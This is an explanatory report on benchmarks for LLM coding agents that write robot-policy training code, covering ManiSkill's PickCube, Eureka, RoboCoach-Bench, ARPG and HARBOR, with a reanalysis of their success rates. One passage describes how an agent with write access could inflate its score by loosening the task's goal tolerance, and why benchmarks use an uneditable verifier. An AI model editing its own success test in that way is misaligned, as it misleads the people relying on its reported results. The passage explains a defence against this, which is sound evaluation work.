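# Benchmarking LLM Coding Agents That Write Training Code for Robot Policies

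## Robot policies, the code that trains them, and what agents are asked to write

A robot policy is the program or neural network that turns a robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, the positions of objects) into actions. In manipulation, where a robot handles objects with an arm and a gripper, most current policies are neural networks, which engineers train by running code on recorded data or in a simulator. Coding agents are language models that edit files, run commands, read the results and continue without a person at each step. They can now write and revise this training code. Benchmarks of this ability give an agent a robot task and measure how often the policy it produces completes the task.

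### One task: picking up a cube

PickCube is a simple task in the robot simulator ManiSkill. A red cube lies on a table in front of a robot arm, and a green sphere marks a point at or above the table. The arm has to grasp the cube and bring it to the sphere.

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* defines the task. At each reset, the simulator puts the cube at a random spot and angle inside a 20-centimetre square, and the goal somewhere over the same square, up to 30 centimetres high. The policy has 50 steps. At every step it receives the gripper's position, the goal's position and a flag for whether the gripper holds the cube, and it returns a movement command. Depending on the setting, it also receives either the cube's exact position or a camera image of 128 by 128 pixels. Roboticists call one attempt, from reset to success, failure or time-out, an episode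 or a rollout.

An episode succeeds if the cube is within 2.5 centimetres of the goal and the arm is still, with joint speeds below 0.2 radians per second. A policy that swings the cube through the goal without stopping therefore fails. The success rate is the share of evaluation episodes that succeed. Hao Su Lab's *Environments*, the documentation for an older version of the task, prescribes 100 evaluation episodes with different starting positions for the arm and cube.

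### Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

The older PickCube comes with 1,000 recorded trajectories that succeed. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce such recordings. In its plainest form, behaviour cloning, the training code shows the network a recorded observation $o_i$, compares the network's output $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ with the recorded action $a_i$, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to shrink the average error:

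$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

This means the policy doesn't have to discover grasping by accident. The weakness of this approach is drift. A small error moves the arm to a position that no demonstration contains, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors build up over the episode.

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The policy starts with more or less random movements, a reward function scores each step, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. A reward for success alone would teach almost nothing here, because random movement practically never carries a cube to a point in the air. Engineers therefore write a dense reward, which also pays for partial progress. For PickCube, ManiSkill uses

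$$r = (1-\tanh 5d) + g + g\,(1-\tanh 5D) + p\,(1-\tanh 5v)$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres from gripper to cube, $D$ is the distance from cube to goal, and $v$ is the speed of the arm's joints. $g$ is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is 1 while the cube is within 2.5 centimetres of the goal and 0 otherwise. On success the code sets $r$ to 5. The first term rises from 0.04 at a distance of 40 centimetres to 0.54 at 10 centimetres, so a policy is always rewarded for moving the gripper closer to the cube, even if it has never touched it.

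Either method can train several kinds of network. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, survey the main families, which differ mostly in how they produce actions:

- Small networks have a few layers and map known positions, or features of an image, to the next action.
- Action chunking transformers (ACT) predict a short sequence of actions at once, which leaves fewer decision points at which errors can build up.
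- Diffusion policies start from random noise and refine it into an action sequence, and they cope well with demonstrations that solve the same situation in different ways.
- Vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from a model pretrained on images and text and continue training on robot data. OpenVLA emits actions as discrete tokens, while π0 generates continuous ones.

### What the training code contains

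| Part | Job in the cube task | Typical change after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Reads demonstrations, pairs observations with actions, rescales both | Fix a misaligned pair, add varied images, drop bad recordings |
| Network | Maps observations to actions | Enlarge it, switch family, predict longer action sequences |
| Reward, or imitation loss | Scores steps, or measures distance from the recorded action | Reweight a stage, add a missing one |
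| Optimiser | Updates the parameters | Change the learning rate, batch size or length of training |
| Evaluation | Runs episodes and applies the success test | Correct a mismatch with training, such as different scaling |

An engineer whose policy fails usually starts by watching rollouts. If the gripper keeps closing two centimetres beside the cube, the cause could be a camera image too coarse to locate the cube, a network that averages over left-handed and right-handed approaches, or a scaling error in the evaluation script. All three look the same on video, so the engineer changes one possible cause, retrains and watches again. Agents make similar edits. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a logged run in which an agent enlarged a diffusion policy, added image and state augmentation, changed the learning-rate schedule and repaired the validation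 code. Many simulators also ship with human-written training code for their tasks, called the platform reference, which benchmarks can use as the human baseline.

### Why running code and falling loss prove little

Training code can run without errors and still produce a useless policy, whereas ordinary software that runs and passes its tests is often close to finished. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Li et al., 2026), which studies agents that write reinforcement-learning environments, scores separately whether the generated code executes without errors and whether training then yields a policy that meets the task's criteria. Environments written by Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 ran without error in nine of ten trials on each of three tasks (an ant-like walker, a humanoid and an arm lifting an object), but none of those trials produced a successful policy. The paper's own system, ARPG,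 produced successful policies in nine, four and four of ten trials on those tasks. ARPG used a different model, GPT-5.2, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the method. This does not affect the gap between execution and success within the Claude Code trials.

Loss is a better signal than a clean exit, but it can still mislead badly. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) scored 82 checkpoints from four imitation-learning policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on a real low-cost arm. Within each policy, lower action error went with higher success, but no more strongly than the number of training episodes did. Between policies the ranking reversed, and the policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. For the diffusion and flow-matching policies, held-out loss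 rose two- to five-fold during training while the error of the actions they output fell by up to 29%. An engineer who followed the common rule of stopping at the lowest validation loss might well have kept a worse policy. The study used one arm on one bench, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the reason for it is general. Held-out error measures the policy in states that a demonstrator reached, while success depends on the states that the policy reaches by its own actions.

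Reward has the same problem in another form. Under ManiSkill's formula, an arm that holds the cube motionless three centimetres from the goal earns about 2.85 points per step, 57% of the maximum, but has a success rate of zero. Policies can also score well by behaving in ways nobody wanted. Li and colleagues cite BIRD, a comparison of methods for automatic reward design. In it, nine of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

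The only good test of a training change is to train a policy and run it, which takes GPU time. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) needed between half an hour and ten hours per policy on tasks from ManiSkill2, the predecessor of ManiSkill3, using cloud machines with one GPU each. They trained with five random seeds per condition because two runs of identical code can produce very different results, so a fair comparison of two reward functions took ten training runs. Learning from images takes even more GPU time. *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (2024), which introduced ManiSkill3, describes image-based reinforcement learning in earlier simulators as too slow to be practical because they often lacked fast parallel rendering.

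Language-model fees can be tiny compared with the cost of GPU time. Li and colleagues report that a full run of Eurekaverse, a system that writes practice terrain for four-legged robots, costs about 15 dollars in language-model fees and takes about 24 hours on eight GPUs. An agent can draft a hundred changes to a training script in an afternoon, but it can test only as many as the GPU budget allows.

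### From reward functions to the whole pipeline

The first systems of this kind automated one row of the table above. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a one-sentence instruction and a description of the scene as Python classes, then trained a policy on the reward function it wrote. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, these policies matched or beat those trained on expert-written rewards.

In the published code for PickCube, one of the tasks, the reward GPT-4 wrote with one worked example in its prompt has the same stages as the expert's (reach, grasp, place). Policies trained on it did better than those trained on the expert's reward. GPT-4's reward gave 0.25 for a grasp and 2.25 for success, while the expert's gave 1 and 5. Both of GPT-4's numbers also appear in the expert reward for Lift Cube, a related task, and the worked examples came from a library of rewards for similar tasks, so the model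 probably adapted a human design. Without an example, it wrote a weighted sum of distances with no stages.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) added a search. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained a policy on each. GPT-4 then revised the best candidate, using a text summary of how the value of each reward component had changed during training. Each search had five rounds, and the team ran five searches per task, producing up to 400 candidate rewards. The rewards equalled or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, or 83%. The paper's abstract says they outperformed experts on 83% of tasks, so that figure seems to include ties. Everything except the reward stayed fixed, including optimiser settings that people had tuned to make the human rewards work well.

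A year later, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to simulator settings in *DrEureka*. A policy trained with a single set of settings often fails on a physical robot, so engineers vary friction, mass and similar quantities during training, which is called domain randomisation. DrEureka first has the model write a reward, with instructions to keep the robot safe. It then changes one physical quantity at a time and records the range over which the trained policy still works. Finally, the model chooses which quantities to vary, and how widely, within those ranges. On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34% faster than those from a human-designed setup. The intermediate steps mattered. Li and colleagues note that with a reward from Eureka alone, without the safety instruction or any randomisation, the real robot's forward speed was zero, and that without the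 measured ranges, 15 of 16 configurations gave jerky or unsafe motion.

By 2026 agents were editing the rest of the codebase too. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies three systems that run the whole training pipeline by changing its code: HARBOR, RoboCoach and ENPIRE. HARBOR splits the work among sub-agents and moves past a stage only after it passes executable checks, which range from importing the code to a short training run. These checks confirm that the code runs, but not that the final policy performs the task as intended.

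Such systems depend heavily on their harness, the software around the model. Dong and colleagues divide it into tools, memory and orchestration, which determines when to call the model, how to verify a result and when to stop. For the cube task, a harness might let the agent launch a training job, return the success rate with a few frames from failed episodes, and keep a log of earlier attempts. The same model can therefore score differently in two harnesses. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experimenter can compare a one-shot condition, in which the model writes its code once without seeing the results, with a closed-loop condition, in which it runs the code, inspects the results and revises. RoboCoach-Bench makes this comparison in simulation.

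### Three different jobs

Published results on "language models programming robots" mix three jobs that exercise different skills.

| Job | The agent writes | People supply | What moves the robot | One test requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward design | A reward function, sometimes simulator settings | Network, optimiser, simulator, success test | A trained network | A training run, then episodes |
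| Training code | Any of data loading, network, reward and optimiser | Task, simulator or demonstrations, success test | A trained network | A training run, then episodes |
| Controller, or code-as-policy | A program that calls perception and motion functions | Those functions, success test | The program itself | One episode, seconds to minutes |

A controller for PickCube could be a dozen lines of code that read the cube's position, move the gripper above it, lower and close the gripper, move the cube to the goal, and hold still. It involves no learning, and when it fails the agent can often trace the fault to a particular line. CaP-X, for instance, benchmarks agents on writing this kind of controller. The approach suits tasks that break down into nameable steps, but it has struggled more with tasks such as insertion, where success depends on contact forces that are hard to put into code.

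A high score in one job is weak evidence of ability in another. Eureka's results came from writing rewards in a codebase where experts had already made every other choice correctly, whereas an agent responsible for all the training code has to recognise when a fault lies in, for example, the data loader rather than the reward. Wider access also creates a risk that is mostly absent from reward design. As Li and colleagues point out, an edit to the training stack can alter the measurement used to judge it. An agent with write access to PickCube's source could raise its success rate by changing the goal tolerance from 0.025 to 0.25 metres. A careful benchmark therefore scores the submitted policy with its own evaluation program, called a verifier, which the agent cannot edit.

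## A controlled comparison in simulation, with and without the agent loop

An agent's policy may work because of the code the agent started from, what the language model already knew, or what the agent learned by running experiments. RoboCoach-Bench tries to separate these explanations. Its developers posted the benchmark in January 2026 as EmboCoach-Bench and later revised the paper under a new title. On every task, they compare three policies: one trained with the platform reference, one from a language model's one-shot edit of the code, and one that the same model develops in a closed loop inside RoboCoach, the team's own harness.

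The only score is the success rate; code quality, loss and reward are not scored. The team says it measures success over 100 evaluation episodes with the simulator's completion test, but the agents' ManiSkill scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 episodes there.

### The tasks and what the agent receives

The benchmark has 32 tasks from four simulation platforms. Fourteen come from MetaWorld, where a single arm does short jobs such as opening a drawer, and ten come from ManiSkill. Four come from RoboTwin, which simulates a two-armed robot, and four from Robomimic, which is known for its human demonstrations. Twenty-five tasks use reinforcement learning and seven use imitation learning. In all 24 MetaWorld and ManiSkill tasks, the policy is a small network of a few layers. Two tasks use ACT, one uses a diffusion policy, and one uses a VLA. The benchmark covers many kinds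 of policy, but most of its tasks involve small networks trained with reinforcement learning.

In 21 tasks the agent starts from working code and has to improve it. In the other 11 it gets a skeleton that includes the connection to the simulator and some templates but lacks the core logic. Three of these 11 repeat tasks from the first group (picking up a cube, pulling a cube, standing a peg upright). Seven more belong to MetaWorld's MT10 protocol, in which one policy learns ten tasks together. The platform reference already scores 1.00 on all seven, so an agent can at best match it.

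Each task comes with a document that gives the goal, rules, advice and conditions for acceptance. The cube-pushing document describes the table, the 50-step episodes and the random starting positions. The agent must write two functions, the reward and a version of it scaled to a maximum of 1, and both must process many simulated environments at once. It may edit only the task definition and a training script for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The task definition also contains the success test, which the document treats as fixed. This task is almost entirely reward design, whereas the RoboTwin tasks let the agent edit much more of the training code.

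The advice document can include promising directions, important hyperparameters and hints about the network, but not a full solution. Models get the same document in the one-shot and closed-loop conditions, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. It does make the comparison with the platform reference harder to interpret, because some of an agent's lead may come from the human-written advice.

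For tools, the agent has a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker. It never controls the robot directly.

### One cycle of the loop

In RoboCoach, a feedback agent decides what to try next and which version of the code to start from, and a coding agent then makes the edits. A logged run on a RoboTwin diffusion policy shows this cycle.

First, RoboCoach copies the source files into a new directory and links to the datasets and model weights without copying them. Every attempt thus leaves its own complete version of the code. The coding agent then edits this copy. In the first logged round it made nine changes in four files, including these:

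| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Channels at the three levels of the denoising network | 256, 512, 1,024 | 384, 768, 1,536 |
| Recent observations the policy receives | 3 | 5 |
| Length of the predicted sequence | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| Actions carried out before the next prediction | 6 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

A larger network needs more memory, so the agent also switched on lower-precision arithmetic and made the code recompute some intermediate results instead of storing them. It capped the size of each parameter update. To make the policy more robust, it varied image brightness by up to 20%, added noise to the recorded joint positions and smoothed the recorded actions.

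The next step is a debug run of ten episodes. RoboCoach keeps a GPU container reserved for the whole session, so error messages come back in seconds. Ten episodes are enough to expose a crash but far too few to rank two working policies.

If the code passes, the agent submits a full training job to a cluster. It sets up its own logging and can check the reward, loss and success curves at any point to see whether the policy is learning, diverging or stuck.

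The trained policy then runs in the simulator, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, writes a short diagnosis from the video. The diagnosis can include details that a loss curve would not reveal. In one example, jerky motion during the approach knocks the object aside before the gripper can close on it.

Finally, the feedback agent reads the job status, the metrics, the end of the log and the video summary. It recommends the next edit and chooses whether to start from the current attempt, the best attempt so far, or the original code. RoboCoach stores the attempts as a tree, with each version of the code and its measured results in one node. An agent with only a running transcript would tend to keep patching its latest version, even after a mistake several rounds earlier.

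The later rounds in the log made much smaller changes. The second turned off augmentation during validation and corrected which dataset's processing the validation loop used. The third changed nothing. The fourth moved the creation of a component for lower-precision training earlier so that saved checkpoints could load. The fifth ensured that the checkpoint directory existed and the last checkpoint was saved. At least two of these repairs fixed problems from the first round, which had introduced both augmentation and lower-precision training.

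The log gives no success rate for individual changes, and with nine of them in one round nobody can say which helped. One of them may have hurt. The smoothing code replaces each recorded action $a_t$ with

$$\tilde a_t = 0.1\,a_t + 0.9\,\tilde a_{t-1}$$

Eight steps after a sudden change in the demonstrator's action, the smoothed version has covered only 57% of the change ($1 - 0.9^8$). The policy acts for at most eight steps before it predicts again. The network was probably learning from actions that lagged behind the demonstrator's. A human engineer could make the same mistake, but would be more likely to notice it if they changed only one thing per round.

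### Results for seven models

| Model | One-shot | Closed-loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.398 | 0.802 | 0.405 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.577 | 0.785 | 0.208 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking | 0.515 | 0.778 | 0.262 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.406 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.418 | 0.754 | 0.337 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.687 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3 Coder-Plus | 0.156 | 0.533 | 0.378 |
| Mean of the seven models | 0.391 | 0.730 | 0.339 |
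| Platform reference | 0.602 | 0.602 | |

These are mean success rates over all 32 tasks. No model reached the platform reference in one shot, but six of the seven passed it in the closed loop. All seven models date from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the difference between the columns is of more lasting interest than the scores themselves.

The closed loop also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, from 42 points in one shot to 27. It changed the ranking too, with Gemini 3.0 Pro moving from fifth place to first. So a model's one-shot score was a fairly poor predictor of how well it could work from feedback.

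The agents' margin over the reference depends on how their scores are averaged. The average model beat the reference by 13 points, and the best single model beat it by 20. Taking the best model for each task gives a mean of about 0.88, which is 27 points above the reference. The 26.5% advantage reported in the abstract of the January version seems to be calculated this way. Someone who has to choose one model in advance should expect a smaller margin.

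Individual tasks differ enormously in what feedback added:

- Standing a peg upright (ManiSkill): the reference scores 0.12. Six of the seven models reached 1.00 in one shot and the seventh model's code crashed. Feedback was almost irrelevant, and a reference that a single edit can lift from 0.12 to 1.00 was probably not a strong one.
- Pushing a puck to a goal (MetaWorld, from working code): the reference scores 0.54. Gemini's one-shot edit made the policy worse, at 0.34, and the closed loop took it to 0.92.
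- Push-T (ManiSkill), where the arm has to push a T-shaped block into a matching outline: the reference scores 0.73. No model reached it with or without feedback, and the best score was 0.62.

On all six ManiSkill tasks with working starting code, the best model's closed-loop score equals its one-shot score. On four of the six that score is 1.00, so it could not improve, but on Push-T and on inserting a peg from the side, the extra rounds didn't help that model.

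### How much of the gain is crash repair

A run whose code crashes scores zero, and crashes explain most of the headline gain from one-shot to closed-loop. The full results cover 224 model-task pairings, and the one-shot code crashed in at least 66 of them. Those 66 account for about 63% of the total gain summed over all pairings.

Some of the crashes are probably the same fault counted several times. Gemini, Kimi and GLM each crashed on all seven MT10 tasks that start from a skeleton. Since MT10 trains one policy for all its tasks, a single bug could easily have produced seven zeros. Recovering those seven tasks accounts for more than half of Gemini's gain.

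In the pairings where the one-shot code did run, the mean success rate rose from about 0.55 to about 0.73. That 18-point gain is still large, and it is the better estimate of what an agent gains from studying a policy that trains but performs badly. The rest of the overall gain comes from fixing crashes that language models, like human programmers, miss when they never run their code.

A closed-loop agent also gets many training runs while the one-shot model gets one, and RoboCoach can return to its best attempt. Some of the 18 points could therefore come from having more tries rather than from feedback. A good control would give the one-shot model the same number of independent attempts, choose the best on one set of episodes, and score it on another. The developers partly concede this, writing that in simpler reinforcement-learning tasks some of the gain may come from conventional code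 repair, reward shaping or hyperparameter search, and little from watching the robot.

### Removing one part of the loop at a time

To see which kinds of feedback matter, the team removed parts of RoboCoach and reran Claude Opus 4.5 on the four RoboTwin tasks.

| Condition | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Full loop | 0.61 |
| Without training curves | 0.57 |
| Without video summaries | 0.56 |
| Without branching search | 0.52 |
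| Without text signals (errors and logs) | 0.50 |
| One-shot | 0.47 |
| Platform reference | 0.49 |

Text matters most. Without it, the agent barely beats the reference, even with curves, video and the tree of attempts. The losses from removing each of the four parts add up to 29 points, about twice the 14 points that separate the full loop from one-shot, so the parts must depend on each other. A video diagnosis, for example, is of little use to an agent that can't get its next version to run.

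The smaller differences may be noise. If each task has 100 evaluation episodes, the standard error of a four-task mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{100}}$$

With the full loop's success rates of 0.54, 0.95, 0.48 and 0.46, this comes to 2.2 points, or about 3 points for the difference between two conditions. The losses from removing text (11 points) and branching (9 points) are well above that, but the losses from removing video (5 points) and curves (4 points) are not. The true uncertainty is larger, because results also vary between training runs of the same code and between runs of the same agent, and the table gives only one number per condition. Li and colleagues' survey of agents that write code for the physical world lists variance among five quantities that readers need to tell progress from regression but that reports rarely state.

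Video had only a modest effect, although RoboCoach's developers present the ability to see physical failures as a main advantage over earlier systems. Video may matter more on tasks that depend on contact, but four tasks are too few to tell. Errors by the video judge could also have limited the benefit. Li and colleagues cite FailBench, a test of how well vision-language models judge manipulation attempts, on which the best of 13 detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An agent that gets a wrong diagnosis this often will sometimes use a training run to fix a fault that isn't there.

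A second experiment keeps the model fixed and changes the whole harness. With GPT-5.2 on 45 RoboTwin imitation-learning tasks, the mean success rate was 0.59 for RoboCoach, 0.38 for ARIS, 0.10 for OpenClaw and 0.08 for Hermes. These names come from the results table, but the paper's text lists different competing systems, so there is some doubt about which ones the team ran.

If the numbers are right, the harness can matter more than the choice of model, since the seven models differ by only 27 points inside RoboCoach. But 0.08 and 0.10 are strangely low. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.23 on the benchmark's own four RoboTwin tasks with no feedback at all. The task sets differ, but the likeliest explanation is that the two weakest harnesses often failed to deliver any working policy. OpenClaw, for example, is a general personal assistant, and the RoboCoach team built its own system around long GPU jobs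 and robot simulators. The comparison shows that an unsuitable harness can cripple a capable model. It says less about how RoboCoach would fare against a rival that somebody had adapted to the job with equal care. (The team also tried RoboCoach on physical arms, in four tasks.)

### When the agent also has to define the learning problem

RoboCoach-Bench gives a crash and a useless policy the same score of zero. It also leaves much of the learning problem to people, since even the skeleton tasks come with the simulator, the robot and the success test in place. The evaluation of ARPG in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, by Hong Je-Gal and colleagues, differs on both counts. The agent gets a description of the task and the robot, and has to write the observations, actions, reward and end conditions for Isaac Lab, a robot simulator from Nvidia. Each attempt gets the separate marks for execution and trained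 success described earlier, and a third for formulation, which is whether the learning problem is sound on paper.

A policy must succeed in at least 16 of 20 fixed episodes to earn the mark for trained success. In the lifting task, success in an episode means holding the object more than 4 centimetres up and within 5 centimetres of its goal for the whole final second.

The five tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, walking with a four-legged "ant", walking with a humanoid, reaching with an arm and lifting an object. With ten attempts per task, each system has 50 attempts in total:

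| System | Model | Sound formulation | Code runs | Trained policy succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Revision from error logs | GPT-5.2 | 13 | 31 | 11 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 19 | 28 | 13 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 47 | 13 |
| ARPG | GPT-5.2 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Claude Code and ARPG used different models, but the GPT-5.2 rows allow a comparison with the model held fixed. GPT-5.2 went from no running environments to 31 when it was given its error logs and up to five rounds of revision. Only 11 of the 50 attempts produced a successful policy, and ten of those were for the cart-pole task, the easiest one.

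This helps explain the RoboCoach-Bench results. Repairing crashes improved results a lot there because people had already defined most of the learning problem, so code that ran had a good chance of training something useful. When the agent defines the problem itself, error messages help it get the environment running but not improve it further, because a badly designed reward raises no exception.

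The failed environments contain some instructive mistakes. In several of Claude Code's ant environments, the reward for moving forward was

$$r_{\text{forward}} = v \cdot h \cdot u$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $h$ measures how well the body faces the target direction and $u$ how upright it is. Each factor is sensible, but multiplying them means that an ant which is half aligned and half upright earns a quarter of the reward for its speed. Early in training nearly every movement is clumsy, so the policy has little reason to move at all. Rewarding speed separately and adding terms for posture avoids this.

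One of Codex's humanoid environments penalised the policy when the robot's base dropped below 1.10 metres. It ended the episode if the base dropped to 0.85 metres or if any part other than a foot touched something with more than 10 newtons of force, so a robot that stumbled seldom had the chance to learn how to recover. Codex's ant environments measured velocity relative to the body in the observations but relative to the world in the reward. These measurements differ once the ant turns, and the environments provided no way to convert between them.

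ARPG tries to prevent such mismatches by making the model work in a fixed order. Separate agents write down the task's parameters, a summary of the robot, the objective, the variables, the constraints, the equations and finally the full definition of states, actions and rewards. Each agent reads the earlier documents and rates its confidence in its own. If the rating is low, a checker diagnoses that one document and sends it back for revision. The system writes code only after this process is finished.

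The order in which the agents write their documents seems to matter a great deal. When Je-Gal and colleagues let the agents write in parallel and kept the checker, the code for reaching and lifting still ran in nearly every attempt, but none produced a successful policy. The checker is useful but unreliable. In an audit of 60 corrections on the humanoid task, the share of checklist items that the documents satisfied rose from 51% to 75%. The corrections fixed 130 violations and introduced 30 new ones, and 16 of the 60 made no net improvement.

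The formulation marks deserve less weight than the marks for trained success. One researcher assigned them without knowing which system had produced what, but used a checklist from the ARPG project, and some of its items favour ARPG's style. Under the ant checklist, for instance, a reward fails if forward progress counts only through other terms, as it tended to in Claude Code's rewards. The success test is automatic and avoids this bias, but ten attempts per task are few. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 17% to 69%, and none in ten with a rate of up to 28%. ARPG's lead on reaching (nine successes against two for Codex and three for Claude Code) is convincing, but its lead on lifting (four against none) is less so.

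The wording of the task also matters. With a long, detailed description of the humanoid task, Codex produced one sound formulation in ten attempts. With a shorter description that left out the explicit cues, it produced seven. Claude Code produced none with either description. The paper suggests that a long specification may distract an agent from more useful general knowledge about walking. If so, RoboCoach-Bench's long task documents may affect how it ranks agents.

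### Checks between stages, and what people write down in advance

*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves past each stage only after executable checks, from installing the simulator to tuning the training algorithm. A typical check sends random commands to a newly written arm controller and compares the position the arm reaches with the commanded position. This exposes controller errors before anyone spends GPU time on a reward.

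Li and colleagues compared HARBOR with a plain coding agent on ManiSkill's cube-pushing task, using Claude Opus 4.7 for both, and then removed parts of HARBOR in turn. Each set-up ran the five-stage pipeline ten times, giving 50 stage results per set-up.

| Set-up | Stages passed (of 50) | Reward stage (of 10) | Tuning stage (of 10) | Minutes | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 29 | 3 | 5 | 186 | $182 |
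| Full HARBOR | 48 | 9 | 9 | 44 | $71 |
| Without separate, parallel sub-agents | 46 | 8 | 8 | 83 | $131 |
| Without checks | 41 | 6 | 6 | 33 | $80 |
| Without templates, references and heuristics | 32 | 2 | 4 | 54 | $120 |

The plain agent installed the software every time and usually built the task. It struggled with the reward and the tuning, the two stages where an agent has to judge a trained policy. This fits the pattern in the ARPG results.

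Removing the checks made HARBOR faster and less reliable. Without them, all ten runs reported success at the stage that connects the training algorithm, but a fault in the video rendering went unnoticed. Such a fault can hinder an agent that relies on video to diagnose why a policy fails. Running the sub-agents separately and in parallel mainly saved time and money.

Removing the templates, references and heuristics caused the largest loss. Without them, HARBOR passed 32 stages, hardly more than the plain agent's 29, even though it still had its checks and parallel trials. So most of HARBOR's reliability advantage on this task came from knowledge that people had written down. A laboratory might reasonably want to package that knowledge for reuse, but a harness's high score then partly reflects the experience of the engineers who built it.

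The same question applies to HARBOR's comparison with Eureka, the reward-search system described earlier, and REvolve, a similar method that evolves rewards. All three used the same Claude model family, time limit and fixed task code in Isaac Lab. Every method lifted a box with two arms in at least 93% of episodes. On stacking three cubes, HARBOR reached 88.5% and the other two scored zero. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to heuristics that people gave HARBOR, which were to build the reward in stages and to activate each stage only once the previous one was complete. Eureka and REvolve had to discover that structure from scratch. On placing a cube in a drawer and closing it, feedback from rollouts seems to have mattered more. HARBOR and REvolve both detected that the arm wasn't lifting the cube high enough and was hitting the drawer, and they reached 94% and 36%. Eureka detected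 neither fault and stayed at zero.

HARBOR can also record what it learns. It took four hours to design the cube-stacking reward the first time and 30 minutes the second time, when it had notes from the first attempt. A benchmark that lets an agent keep notes between runs therefore has to report which run it is scoring.

HARBOR's success depended heavily on the simulator. Li and colleagues had it build four manipulation tasks in each of four simulators, trained every policy with five random seeds, and evaluated each seed over 4,096 episodes, which leaves far less sampling noise than RoboCoach-Bench's protocol. In Isaac Lab, success rates ranged from 88.5% to 100%. In MJLab, a newer simulator, the box task reached 100% again, but stacking fell to 22%, the drawer task to 12%, and grasping with a multi-fingered hand to zero. According to the logs, HARBOR failed to find physics settings under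 which the robot could be controlled stably. The tasks were the same in both simulators, so HARBOR lacked knowledge of MJLab itself.

Tuning existing code was easier. On 12 established tasks in three simulators, the settings HARBOR found for standard algorithms matched or beat the defaults in 11 cases. It could choose settings that took up to twice as long to train, which may account for some of the improvement. On one of Isaac Lab's cube-lifting tasks, all three algorithms learned practically nothing with their default settings, while PPO learned well with HARBOR's settings. Li and colleagues expect HARBOR to need many rounds of repair, or to fail outright, on new tasks about which it has no prior knowledge.

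## How far the reported success rates can be trusted

On RoboCoach-Bench, the best model's closed-loop policies succeeded in 80% of episodes on average, compared with 60% for the platform references. How much this 20-point lead means depends on how good the references are, how many episodes are behind each score, which attempt is scored, and how the scores are averaged. *From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents the benchmark, includes a table of every model's score on every task, so outsiders can check much of this. The recounts and probabilities below are this report's own calculations from that table, not results from the paper.

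### Two easy tasks supply almost half of the lead

Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best model in the closed loop, beat the references by a total of 6.41 over the 32 tasks, or 0.20 per task. The total breaks down like this:

| Tasks | Number | Sum of Gemini's leads | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a peg and pulling a cube (ManiSkill), each counted twice | 4 | 2.90 | 0.73 |
| Other ManiSkill tasks | 6 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
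| MetaWorld, reference below 1.00 | 7 | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| MetaWorld, reference at 1.00 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Imitation learning (RoboTwin and Robomimic) | 7 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Reinforcement learning in Robomimic | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The benchmark uses the same reference scores (0.12 for peg lifting and 0.43 for cube pulling) for the working-code and skeleton versions of each task. All seven models reached 1.00 on both tasks in the closed loop. If the references had also scored 1.00, Gemini's average lead would have been 11 points instead of 20.

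The references are shipped code, and nobody gave an engineer the same task document, GPU time and number of attempts as the agents. Lei and colleagues call this code "functional but sub-optimal" when they describe it as the agents' starting point, but strong and refined by years of community use when they describe it as a baseline. They also write, correctly, that the reference is not an upper bound on what people can do.

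Six of the seven models solved peg lifting in one shot, so human engineers probably know the fix already. The paper is less careful here than elsewhere when it attributes the 0.12 on this task to the difficulty of designing a reward and suggests that agents can find solutions beyond human intuition.

Several of the benchmark's reference scores appear weak compared with results in ManiSkill's own publications. *ManiSkill3* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO reached nearly 100% on the cube-picking task from section one's example after about a minute of training on one GPU. The benchmark's reference for that task is reasonably close, at 0.92. For pushing a cube, the reference is 0.51, whereas Tao and colleagues report 0.81 for plain behaviour cloning with 1,000 demonstrations and 0.97 for ACT. For inserting a peg from the side, the reference is 0.00, whereas they report 0.43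 for ACT and 0.66 for a diffusion policy.

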